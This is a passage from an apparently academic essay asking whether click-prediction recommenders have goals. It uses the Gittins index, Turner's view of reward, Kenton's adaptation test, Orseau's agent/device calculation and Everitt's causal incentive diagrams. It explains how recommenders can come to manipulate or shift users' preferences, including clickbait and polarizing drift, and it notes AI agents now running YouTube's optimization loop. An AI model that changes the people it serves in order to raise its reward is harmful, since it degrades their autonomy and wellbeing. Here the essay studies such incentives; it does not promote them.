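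The copy and the original start to behave differently when the world changes and training continues. If the weaker video stops bringing people back, the reinforcement learner will eventually drop it, because showing it no longer produces reward. The copy will keep showing it until someone updates the original and copies it again. Arguments about dangerous agents depend on the agents' ability to find new routes to an outcome when old ones fail, so a system's history is useful evidence about what it will do next. That history matters much less to someone who only wants to know how the present feed affects people.

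### Exploration as acting for later benefit

A bandit learner that explores gives up clicks now for information that will bring more later. This looks like instrumental behaviour, and Butlin's phrase "not generally" allows exceptions.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) works through a small problem of this kind. A player has one open box containing a prize of 10 and two closed boxes that cost 1 each to open. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The player can open any number of boxes but keep only one prize.

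A player who thinks one step ahead compares each closed box with the 10 she already has. Opening Box 1 gains her 4 half of the time, so after the cost of 1 it is worth 1/2 × 4 − 1 = 1. Opening Box 2 is worth 1/5 × 8 − 1 = 0.6. She therefore opens Box 1 first, and opens Box 2 only if Box 1 is empty, which gives her 11.3 on average. She would average 11.4 if she opened Box 2 first, and Box 1 only if Box 2 was empty. Opening Box 2 first is better, even though it is worth less by itself, because of what she can still do afterwards.

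Opening the boxes changes what the player knows but not what is in them. The same is true of bandits. *Bandit problems and the four classes of policies*, a mailing-list post, describes a bandit problem as a dynamic program (a problem of choosing well over a series of states) in which the state is the learner's belief about each option. Under this description, a bandit's actions affect its later states, so Butlin's claim that the state doesn't change is true only of the environment.

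Whether this makes a bandit an agent depends on how it explores. If a recommender shows a random post on one visit in ten, its engineers weighed later clicks when they chose that rate, and the recommender itself doesn't weigh them. This puts it in much the same position as the supervised copy. A learner that calculates the value of information, as the player above should, does choose actions for what they make possible later. But its designers supplied the calculation and the structure of the problem, and Butlin doesn't count planning with a supplied model as agency. The learner does find out the click rates for itself, though, so the case is borderline and seems fairly described as "a thin form of acting for later benefit".

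Calling such a learner an agent would do little to support the argument in *Human Compatible*, because the later benefit comes from knowing users' tastes better rather than from changing them.

### Less demanding tests

Butlin's definition is one of the stricter ones that a click predictor might have to meet. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) points out that reinforcement learning is not the only way to build agents, and some philosophers don't require any particular kind of training. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict its behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, on this criterion, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is good evidence that they are agents.

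Dung uses Dennett's test for the lowest level of goal-directedness. A pocket calculator fails the test because talking about goals doesn't help explain what it does. A chess program passes, and so does a large language model, which Dung says has the goal of predicting text accurately. By the same reasoning, a click predictor might have the goal of predicting clicks accurately, and the recommender built around it might have the goal of getting clicks.

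Someone who thinks that a recommender wants clicks will sometimes predict its behaviour wrongly. They will expect it to give up one click today for three tomorrow, but a recommender that ranks posts by their predicted probability of a click won't do that. To predict correctly, they have to narrow the goal to a click on the present impression, which only restates the ranking rule. That description can still be useful to a person who has never seen the code. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. If so, a yes or no answer to whether the recommender is an agent would be incomplete. But a goal this narrow gives the recommender no reason to influence a user's later tastes.

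Click recommenders also meet the definition in *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) only in a limited way. The paper identifies agency with the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. A click recommender does something like this when it estimates how a user would respond to each candidate post and then shows only a few, but its estimates extend only to the next click.

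### Shah and Vendrov on planning in new situations

AI safety researchers have had their own version of this dispute. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued that work on recommenders would help to align advanced AI with human values. The two problems share technical questions, such as how to learn from human feedback and how to withstand deliberate manipulation. Recommenders also have billions of users, so researchers could quickly find out which ideas work. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving alignment for recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the problem for advanced AI.

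Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, expected little of this benefit. He wrote that the core feature of alignment is that the system "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in new situations, and that recommenders do neither.

Vendrov replied that this seemed to be the crux. He wasn't sure what Shah meant by "deliberately and intentionally", but he said that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, "a small, but increasing fraction", could definitely produce complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. He added that they work in a changing world and regularly meet new situations, unlike systems in the toy environments common in alignment research. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. He said that most reinforcement learning systems he knew of seemed to repeat whatever had worked well in the past, with the possible exception of the very largest, such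 as AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned to play board games and complex video games.

The exchange took place around October 2021, when a note added to the essay conceded another of Shah's points, that the evidence tying recommenders to concrete harms was weak. Neither man named a recommender that had done what Vendrov described, so the factual question stayed open. Vendrov was also talking about reinforcement learners, so his reply doesn't cover click predictors even if he was right. Handling new situations doesn't show that a system plans, either. A click predictor scores new posts for new users by extending old patterns.

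Shah set a higher standard than Butlin did. DQN learns to repeat moves that led to high scores, so it is an agent by Butlin's standard, but Shah would presumably group it with systems that repeat what worked. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes a further distinction that is closer to Shah's. He argues that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward with a model of their environment may also act for reasons. A click predictor meets neither standard. A recommender that has learned from long-term rewards but has no model to search with would meet only the lower one. People who disagree about whether such a recommender is an "agent" may still agree about everything it does.

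### Turner on reward and what a trained system aims at

Russell and Butlin both treat reward as a guide to what a reinforcement learner pursues. Alex Turner (2022) disagrees in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward is a signal that reshapes a system during training, and that the system need not come to pursue it. His example is an AI that puts trash in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens whatever in the system recognized the trash and moved it. If the AI later discovers the button, it has no particular reason to seize it, because no reward ever followed thoughts of pressing it.

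Turner argues that although training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target in every training task is the only red object, a system that seeks red things does as well in training as one that seeks reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who want other things.

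Turner later noted that the essay addresses a family of methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Other researchers thought he had overstated the point. Paul Christiano replied that if a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so he would usually expect training to favour the first. Steve Byrnes preferred to say that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. Even this weaker claim implies that we can't infer an agent's goal just from the reward used to train it.

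Turner says that his argument about reward also applies to training loss. A click predictor that wanted a low loss would prefer users who hardly ever click, since they are the easiest to predict. But training a model to reduce its loss doesn't make it want a low loss, any more than pressing a reward button makes a trash-collecting AI want the button pressed. The argument also weakens Russell's premise that a system that maximizes some quantity learns whatever actions raise it. A reinforcement learner rewarded for watch time might learn to show cliffhangers late at night, and a frozen copy would keep showing them even after they stopped raising watch time.

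The case against goals in click predictors has to rest on Butlin's point that their training gives no credit for later effects. Turner's argument doesn't show that click predictors lack goals, because training does give the AI in his example a goal, which is to tidy away trash rather than to get reward.

The argument also doesn't apply to the decision rule, because engineers write the instruction to show the item with the highest p(click) and the recommender doesn't have to learn it through training. Turner accepts that a design can be a reward maximizer by construction, and gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent. A click recommender maximizes estimated clicks by construction, one impression at a time.

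A simple click-prediction recommender can seem to pass Turner's test for a "reward optimizer", a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If 9% of viewers tap one post by accident because of its layout, and 7% open another because it interests them, the recommender will show the first, but only because accidental taps are already in its logs. If a software fault began to record a click on every post with a certain tag, the recommender would not favour those posts until it had logged enough false clicks to raise its estimates.

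## The case that the answer depends on what is counted as the system

A software fault that logs false clicks on certain posts will change what a recommender shows only if the company retrains the model on those logs. Whether the recommender responds to clicks therefore depends on whether "the recommender" means only the trained model or also the process that retrains it. On the third view of the dispute, much of the disagreement about goals comes from such choices about what to count as the system.

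### Testing for agency by changing the world

*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, turns this idea into an experiment. It counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A profit-seeking firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so the rock isn't an agent.

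The paper's worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. An experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough tries to learn about the change, because a single surprise would fool any agent. The mouse passes the test if it learns to head left.

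To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter could next hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, because its position no longer affects what it gets, while a mouse that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will keep adjusting.

A thermostat fails the test on its own but passes when the process that created it is included. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, but designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and his colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A policy that no longer learns won't change when its actions start to have different effects, but training with those effects would have produced a different policy. The training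 process is therefore an agent, and the frozen policy generally is not. Butlin reaches the opposite verdict from the policy's history. Kenton and his colleagues admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an insight because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

### Three boundaries around one recommender

Suppose a group of users click on 12% of the football videos they see and 6% of the cookery videos. A recommender that shows whichever has the higher estimated click rate will show them football. Then the season ends, and the true rate for football falls to 3%. A frozen click model will still estimate 12% and keep showing football, so it fails the test.

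Many real models take the user's recent activity as an input, so their recommendations can change without retraining. For example, a frozen model may have learned that people who scroll past five football videos in a row seldom click on the sixth, so it will switch the feed to cookery. But the rule that maps histories to rankings stays the same, just as a thermostat follows the same rule whether the heating is on or off. Such a model can cope only with the kinds of change that its training data contained.

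Now suppose that engineers retrain the model every night on the last 30 days of logs, with the same number of football videos in each day's log. After d days at the new rate, the average click rate in the logs is 12 − 0.3d percent. This average drops below 6% after 20 days, and the recommender then switches to cookery. Counted together, the model and its retraining pass the test, with a delay of about three weeks.

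For the further experiment, suppose advertisers stop paying for clicks and start paying for minutes watched. The nightly retraining would still fit clicks, and the recommender would still rank by them, but engineers and managers would notice the missing revenue and change the ranking rule. YouTube made this kind of change in 2012, when it switched from clicks to watch time. In this larger system, which includes the people, clicks are a means to something else, as the mouse's position was.

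| What one counts as the system | Does it adapt if users click on different things? | Does it adapt if clicks stop paying? | What it is after, by this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen click model and ranking rule | No | No | Nothing |
| The same, retrained every night | Yes, after a delay | No | Clicks |
| The same, with engineers and managers | Yes | Yes | Revenue, or whatever else the company wants |

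One can also draw the system's boundary inside the recommender. *Discovering Agents* analyses a reinforcement learning design in which a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" follows the critic's advice. The critic alone aims at accurate estimates and the actor alone aims at high ones, but together they aim at reward. A click recommender has a similar structure, with the click predictor as the critic and the ranking rule as the actor, although engineers write the ranking rule by hand. The claims that the predictor aims only at accuracy and that the recommender aims at clicks may therefore both be true.

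The result also depends on which quantities the investigator measures. The paper points out that if its method has no data on what an agent ultimately values, it will label that thing's immediate causes as the goal. An outsider who could observe a platform's clicks but not its revenue would conclude that clicks were the company's goal.

### A/B tests as an outer loop

Companies adapt their recommenders mainly through A/B tests. Engineers randomly assign users to either the current recommender or a new version, then compare the two groups on the company's metric, such as time spent. If the new version does better, it usually replaces the old one. Over many tests, this process forms an outer loop that slowly selects among recommenders by their results.

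The tests are rigorous, but Rohde (2024) argues in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice* that the way teams choose what to test is not rigorous. A team typically trains a new model on a proxy, such as how often the same people look at two items, and hopes that a better score on the proxy will bring a better result with live users. According to Rohde, the team has no principled way to know beforehand whether one proxy is better than another. Models trained this way often supply the candidate items, and a large click model then makes the final selection.

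Selection can raise a metric even when nobody knows in advance which changes will work or why. Suppose a company tests 100 changes whose true effects on time spent follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. About half of them help, each raising time spent by 0.08% on average. If the tests are accurate and the effects add together, keeping the changes that help raises time spent by about 4%.

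An A/B test also counts effects that a click predictor's training leaves out. Rohde complains that the test discards the details of what happened to each user and keeps only the total. This makes it harder for engineers to learn why a version won, but the total includes all the time users spent, whatever the reason. If something a new version shows in the first week brings people back in the second, a two-week test counts the extra visits in that version's favour, but it misses any effects after the test ends. The test can also understate differences between versions, because people in one group talk to people in the other, and some people have accounts in both.

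The outer loop can therefore preserve behaviours that nobody chose. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) describes regularities that survive because selection favours them, and says the rules behind them need not be written down anywhere, just as the principles of aerodynamics are not written down in a bird's wing. If showing cliffhangers late at night lengthens visits, versions that do so will tend to win their tests, even if no engineer has noticed the behaviour.

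In a large company, the pursuit of the metric may not belong to any single model or team. Rohde describes a recommender that chooses items by multiplying two estimates, the probability of a click and the probability that a click leads to a purchase. A different team is likely to build each model and choose its input data. Each team can improve its predictions without knowing whether sales will rise, and the company finds out from an A/B test.

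Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe the arrangement at YouTube as two nested optimization problems. Let Φ stand for everything that engineers can change, such as the network's structure and the definition of its reward. At the lower level, training produces the model weights θ*(Φ) by minimizing a loss. At the upper level, the company looks for

Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ))

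within limits on cost, where M stands for the "north star" metrics that it measures on live users. YouTube's ranking model in this work uses reinforcement learning, but the two levels would look the same around a click predictor. The lower level would minimize prediction error while the upper level maximized engagement.

### Whether the goal belongs to the company

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, offers a condition that helps make the case for a goal in this larger process. He thinks talk of goals is justified when it reveals a unity that a mechanical description would miss. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and an account of its nerves and muscles wouldn't show what these activities have in common. A company that changes its ranking weights, replaces clicks with watch time and starts sending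 notifications has also done several mechanically different things, but each was meant to raise engagement, or did raise it in a test. When one method fails, the company looks for another. A click recommender does nothing so varied, and its ranking rule already accounts for what its choices have in common.

One objection is that the larger process has a goal because it includes people who have one. A carpenter with a hammer is also a goal-directed system, but that doesn't show that the hammer is goal-directed. The adaptation test doesn't rule out such cases, since even a thermostat passes it if its designers are counted as part of the system.

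One way to locate the goal is to imagine the process with one part missing. Without its engineers and managers, a recommender with automatic retraining would keep adjusting to clicks, but it would never switch to ranking by watch time. Without the recommender, the company would still try to hold people's attention, perhaps by hiring editors to choose the front page. So it seems that the retrained recommender pursues clicks and the company pursues engagement. Russell could accept this, because his examples of agents include corporations. But then the familiar stories about feeds would mainly be evidence of what companies do with AI tools, and only weak evidence of what AI systems do by themselves.

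This objection assumes that people run the outer loop, which is becoming less true. At YouTube, Wang and colleagues handed much of it to agents based on Google's Gemini language models. One agent proposes changes to the ranking model's code and scores them on logged data. Another picks the most promising candidates, tests them on live users and records the results for the next round. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with about one to ten for human teams. In two weeks, the agents found settings for the ranking model's reward that improved metrics both for YouTube as a whole and for the part of the site concerned, after engineers had failed to find any in several months. On average, the agents' improvements to the YouTube-wide metric beat those from 64% of the previous six months' manual launches.

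The instructions to these agents list the live metrics to raise, in order of importance, and limit how far certain others may move. The outer loop at YouTube therefore contains an AI system that is given the operator's metrics and chooses changes for their expected effect on them. No click predictor does this, so these agents are a better place to look for goal-directed AI at a video platform than the model that ranks the videos. The loop's measured gains are still modest. The largest YouTube-wide gain from a single change on the main surface was 0.06%, and three of the seven changes reported there had no statistically significant effect on that metric, though two of those three were worth making because they shortened training.

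Other companies are also giving this work to AI systems. Meta (2026) has built an agent that runs experiments on its advertising models, a cycle that used to take engineers days or weeks. *MLE Agents* (2026) reports that a model developed by such agents raised the volume of searches by 0.23% in a large A/B test. In that work, engineers still set the objective, decide where to search and review the final model. In *AutoLR* (2026), engineers decide which candidates may enter a live test and which go to all users. People also choose the metrics at YouTube. The objection therefore still holds for the choice of goal, but AI systems do a growing share of the work of pursuing it.

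### Agency as a way of describing a system

The thought experiment with missing parts assumes there is a fact about where the goal is. Dennett's test is whether ascribing a goal helps people predict a system, so it depends more on the person describing the system. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. People who take it assume that the system will behave rationally, as *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains. One alternative is to predict behaviour from the system's physical make-up.

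Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y, and compares two families of explanation. A "device" follows some rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" has some goal u and mostly takes the best action for achieving it. Each explanation gets a prior weight w, which can be larger for simpler explanations, and the observer adds up how well each family predicted the outputs:

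M_device = Σ w_d P(y | x, device d)

M_agent = Σ w_u P(y | x, agent with goal u)

If the two families start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent)

The test case was a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent family made its path about 940 times as likely as the device family did, so the probability that it was an agent was 99.9%. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device family made its path nearly 300 million times as likely as the agent family did. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, so a system doesn't have to be competent to count as one.

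Orseau and his colleagues also discuss two less clear-cut machines. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, only reacts to the current position. But describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

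A click recommender can resemble either machine, depending on what the observer treats as its input. If the inputs are the click estimates, the system is just the ranking rule. "Output the post with the highest number" and "try to get the highest number" are then equally simple and predict the same choices. If both the device and agent explanations give each of ten observed choices a probability of 95%, each scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the probability of agency is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.60) = 0.5. If the inputs are users' histories, the system also includes the click model, and a full device description has to list all of the model's weights. "It tries to get a click on this post" is much shorter, and an observer who knew the users well could predict the feed from it, so the probability of agency rises above 0.5.

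The calculation also confirms how narrow that goal is. Suppose the observer finds ten occasions when one post was the most likely to get an immediate click but another would have brought more clicks over the month, and the recommender chose the first post every time. An agent that pursued monthly clicks and made mistakes 5% of the time would do this with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

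*Discovering Agents* criticizes this method for considering only what a system actually does. The rock in the pipe could pass as an agent because it happens to be the right size, and a frozen click model could pass as one until the football season ends. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, add that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids. One of Xu and Rivera's measures compares how likely a policy would be if it were optimal for rewards in a few situations with how likely it would be if it were optimal for rewards everywhere. They expect policies suited to rare rewards to be more far-sighted. A recommender rewarded for clicks on every impression would presumably score low.

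Abel and colleagues make the most general argument that agency is relative. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions first requires a further, arbitrary choice. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. One can dismiss such goals as meaningless only by using a principle that can't be derived from the behaviour itself.

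Their point about adaptation applies to the frozen click model that takes recent activity as an input. When a user loses interest in football, the model's output changes but its rule doesn't, so whether it has adapted depends on whether an observer counts any change in output or only a change in the rule. Observers who differ on this would still agree about every video the model will show.

### Whether a relative answer is an empty one

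If the choice of description is arbitrary, people who argue about whether recommenders have goals may not be disagreeing about anything. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay on Dennett and AI safety, recommends that people stop debating whether AI systems will "be agents". Abel and colleagues more cautiously say it is unclear which principles for choosing a description are defensible, and they call for research on this.

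In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that a pattern can depend on a point of view and still be real. A pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, even if no one ever finds that description. Two people can see different patterns in the same data and both be right. In his example, Jones bets on a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown bets on a complicated pattern and makes fewer, and both get rich if both patterns are real.

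Bets on a feed would work in the same way. Somebody who knows the current model's scores will predict tomorrow's feed well. Ignoring the model and assuming that the company wants people's attention would work badly for that bet, but it might have led somebody to predict that YouTube would stop ranking by clicks once misleading thumbnails had filled the site. Somebody who bets that a click predictor will give up clicks today to make its users easier to please next month will lose money. We are free to choose among these descriptions, but some predict better than others.

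Because the answer depends on what is counted as the system, people have to specify which system they mean, but the dispute is still substantive. A passenger's speed has one definite value when measured from the train and another when measured from the ground. Similarly, by the adaptation test, "the recommender pursues clicks" is false of a frozen model and true of a retrained one, and anyone with access to the system could check both claims.

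Where to draw the system's boundary depends on the question being asked. If a government banned a certain kind of video, the frozen model would be a poor guide to what happened next, because the company would look for other ways to keep people watching. But someone asking whether AI systems develop troublesome goals by themselves has to exclude the people at the company, which usually leaves the click model, its ranking rule and its retraining.

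Changing the boundary partway through an argument leads to mistakes. The company persistently looks for new ways to raise engagement, and the click model runs without human supervision from one moment to the next. Calling both "the algorithm" can make it sound as if a single machine does both. *Human Compatible* runs some risk of this, because it claims that an algorithm that maximizes click-through learns to change people to get more clicks. On the narrower boundary, that claim is only about the retrained recommender. The recommender does adapt to what users click on, but this doesn't show that it gains by changing what they like.

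## Whether a click predictor gains by changing its users

Suppose a recommender has two items to show. Every user clicks on item A with probability 0.10. Users click on item B with probability 0.08 the first time they see it and 0.20 the second time, as might happen with a song people like more after hearing it once. Each user visits twice and sees one item per visit.

A myopic recommender shows A because 0.10 is higher than 0.08. On the second visit the user still hasn't seen B, so the recommender shows A again, for a total of 0.20 expected clicks. A planner that counts both visits shows B twice, for 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 expected clicks. (Showing one of each brings only 0.18.) If the planner discounts the second visit by γ, showing A twice is worth 0.10 + 0.10γ and showing B twice is worth 0.08 + 0.20γ, so it shows B whenever γ exceeds 0.2.

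A system that predicts each click separately doesn't account for this gain. But it may still end up showing B to everyone, because engineers retrain it on the clicks of users it has already changed.

### Drift without planning

Suppose the click predictor ignores each user's history, so it has a single estimate for B that covers everybody. Let s be the share of B's impressions that went to people who had seen it before. The click rate for B in the logs is then

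0.08(1 − s) + 0.20s = 0.08 + 0.12s

which passes A's 0.10 once s exceeds 1/6.

Exploration can raise s that far. If the platform picks an item at random on one visit in ten, B appears on 5% of visits, and at first nearly all of those showings go to users who haven't seen it before. If the same users keep coming back, about 16% of B's showings will be to repeat viewers after eight visits each, and about 18% after nine. At the next retraining, the estimate for B is just above 0.10, and the recommender starts showing B to everyone. That raises s further, and the estimate climbs towards 0.20. The recommender has changed its whole audience and roughly doubled its clicks, although no part of it compared the two outcomes.

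The size of the gain doesn't determine whether this happens, because with the same users and the same training, the recommender can settle on either item depending on where it starts. If every user visits only twice before a new user replaces them, exploration leaves s at 0.025. The model then estimates B's click rate at 8.3% and keeps showing A, even though B would bring 0.28 clicks per user instead of 0.20. If editors had promoted B at the start, s would be close to one half, and the model would estimate B's click rate at about 14% and keep showing B.

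A predictor that takes each user's history as an input estimates B's click probability at 0.08 for new users and 0.20 for those who have seen it, so the recommender shows A to new users and B to the others. New users see B only through exploration. If exploration shows B at random on 5% of visits, 64% of users will have seen it within 20 visits, and the recommender will show it to them regularly from then on.

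| Learner | New users get | Users who have seen B get | Clicks from a two-visit user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores history, before drift | A | A | 0.20 |
| Ignores history, after drift | B | B | 0.28 |
| Tracks history | A | B | 0.20 |
| Planner with γ above 0.2 | B | B | 0.28 |

(The table leaves out random showings.) The cruder predictor can therefore collect more clicks than the better one, by accident.

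Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a similar mismatch in a contextual bandit. The bandit treats each user's tastes as fixed, but every recommendation shifts them slightly towards the item shown. The parameter *a* controls how strongly the bandit favours the items it rates highest.

Their equations are easy to solve for one user and two opposite items, placed at +1 and −1 on a scale of taste. In the long run the user's taste, x, equals the average position of the items the bandit shows, which gives

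x = tanh(ax)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If a is below 1, the only solution is x = 0, and the user ends up in the middle. If a is 2, the middle becomes unstable. The user drifts to about +0.96 or −0.96, and one of the two items fills 98% of the slots. Early luck can decide which. Lankireddy and colleagues draw the general conclusion that bandits which exploit more can polarize their users. Exploration protects users here, because showings of opposite items cancel out, whereas in the two-item example exploration sets off the drift.

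### Telling drift from planning

A recommender can show B to people for three reasons. It may show B for a purpose such as exploration and change people as a side effect. It may respond to a change that has already happened, as the history-tracking predictor does when it shows B to people who have come to like it. Or it may show B in order to change people, as the planner does on the first visit. Arguments about dangerous agents depend on a system doing the third.

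It may be impossible to tell the reason from feeds alone, since the drifted model and the planner show the same items. Their feeds would differ if seeing B made people more likely to click on a third item, C, but not on B itself. Say everyone clicks on B at 8%, new users click on C at 6%, and people who have seen B click on C at 20%. The planner shows B and then C, for an average of 0.28 clicks. Both click predictors estimate B at 8%, below A's 10%, however often engineers retrain them, so they show B only at random. Drift can favour an item only if the extra clicks fall on later showings of that same item.

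This is not quite true of real predictors, because they estimate click rates from features such as topic. If B and C are both political videos and the model's features don't distinguish them, clicks on C will raise its estimate for B. A click predictor could come to favour a whole topic that people click on more as they see more of it. But if its features distinguish gardening videos from political ones, it couldn't learn to show somebody gardening videos today because they make him more likely to click on political videos next month.

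Click predictors also change people even when this reduces clicks. Imagine a clickbait item that 12% of new users click on, and suppose everyone shown it then trusts the site less and clicks on everything half as often. Either predictor will show it on the first visit, because 12% beats A's 10%, and again on the second, because 6% beats 5%. Showing it twice yields 0.18 clicks per user, fewer than the 0.20 from showing A twice. A recommender that changed its users to gain clicks would avoid this item, at least on the first visit.

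*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a clickbait example to argue that a short horizon doesn't guarantee that a system won't influence people. The paper distinguishes three effects of a longer horizon: it allows kinds of influence that take many steps, it gives later gains more time to make up for an early loss, and it brings long-run losses into account, which can make a system drop clickbait. In the paper's main example, exposing a man called Bob to conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time, because he dislikes them, and +100 each time after that, because they have changed him. The total score is positive only from the third step.

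Russell co-authored that paper and also worked with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) on *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which attributes the direct incentive to manipulate users to systems trained over long horizons. The two-item example supports this claim, which is narrower than the one in *Human Compatible*.

A recommender can also change tastes because its designers intended it to. *Influencing Bandits* (2024) describes a bandit designed to shift a population's preferences. An ordinary bandit is built on the assumption that recommendations don't change preferences, and its objective doesn't include them. The designers of this bandit had to drop that assumption and make preferences part of the objective.

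### Incentives in a causal diagram

Checking for the incentive by hand is easy with two items but impractical with millions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for it in the structure of the problem instead. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, one node represents the system's decision and another represents the utility it maximizes. They then check which other variables the system could use to increase its utility.

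Their term for this is an instrumental control incentive. Let D be the decision, X the variable in question and U the utility. Write U(X_d) for the utility that would result if the system made its usual decision but X took the value it would have had under some other decision, d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[ U(X_d) ] ≠ E[ U ]

for some d. Put informally, it would matter to the result if the system could choose its effect on X separately from its other effects.

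In the two-item example, D is the item shown on the first visit, X is the user's taste afterwards, and U is the number of clicks over both visits. On the second visit, the recommender shows whichever item the user is more likely to click. The best choice for the first visit is B, which gives a total of 0.28. If the first visit still showed B but the user had the taste she would have had after seeing A, the recommender would show her A on the second visit, and the total would fall to 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. Because the two totals differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her taste.

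If U counts only the click on the first visit, the best decision is A, worth 0.10. Giving her the taste she would have had after seeing B doesn't change U, because the first visit is already over. There is therefore no incentive to change her taste.

Everitt and colleagues prove that one can often skip the arithmetic. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a path of arrows from D through X to U. They apply this to a system that recommends a series of posts and maximizes clicks:

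posts → user's later opinion → clicks

The path runs through the user's opinion, so the system may gain by influencing it. They suggest, for instance, that posts which stir up strong emotions could make it easier to predict what the user will click on. They then change the objective to the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinion. Posts still affect the user's later opinion, but that opinion no longer affects the score:

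posts → predicted clicks ← model of original opinion

Removing the path through later opinion also removes the incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), explains why they cut this arrow. Designers can do little to stop posts from influencing people, but they can choose an objective that ignores the influence.

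The diagram for a recommender that maximizes the immediate click has to stop at that click, so tastes that form afterwards are not on any path to it. *MONA* (2025) proves a similar result about a training method that makes reinforcement learning myopic. The myopic learner has control incentives only over the state and rewards that directly follow its action, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has them over all later states and rewards.

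An objective that rewards only immediate clicks still leaves an incentive to influence the user's state of mind between seeing a post and clicking on it. A headline gets clicks by arousing curiosity or anger for a second or two. Clickbait exploits this, and shortening the objective's time horizon can't remove the incentive. But the incentive is to affect a passing mood, not to cause the lasting change of opinion that worries Russell.

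A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, because the diagram doesn't show how strong each effect is. The arrows could be the same even if seeing B made no difference to anyone, and then there would be nothing to gain. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that the criteria cover a single agent making a single decision, so they apply to a feed of many decisions only if the rule for the later ones is fixed, as above. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a control incentive concerns what an optimal policy would gain or lose, while an intention concerns why a system chose its policy. If the utility is clicks over two visits, there is an incentive to change the users, but neither click predictor's training responds to it.

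Everitt and colleagues also deliberately exclude side effects from their definition. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, by which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system. The clickbait recommender has an incentive to influence its users' lasting tastes under this definition, but not under the narrower one. People who want to know whether a feed will change its users may prefer the broader definition, but it doesn't distinguish changing people as a side effect from changing them as a means to something else.

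### When engineers fit the click model to past users

An ordinary click recommender resembles the redesigned system more than the original one, because it too ranks posts by predicted clicks. *Discovering Agents* shows that even if a recommender has no incentive to change users' opinions, its choices may still depend on how those opinions change.

The paper adds a node to the diagram for the rule behind each variable, such as the rule by which posts change a user's opinion. It then asks which rules would change if another one did. Engineers usually fit click models to data from people who had already seen earlier recommendations. If posts changed people in a different way, the data would be different, so the fitted model would be different, and so would the recommendations:

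how posts change opinion → how the model predicts clicks → which posts the system shows

The original diagram has no room for this chain, because it shows only what happens once the click model is in place.

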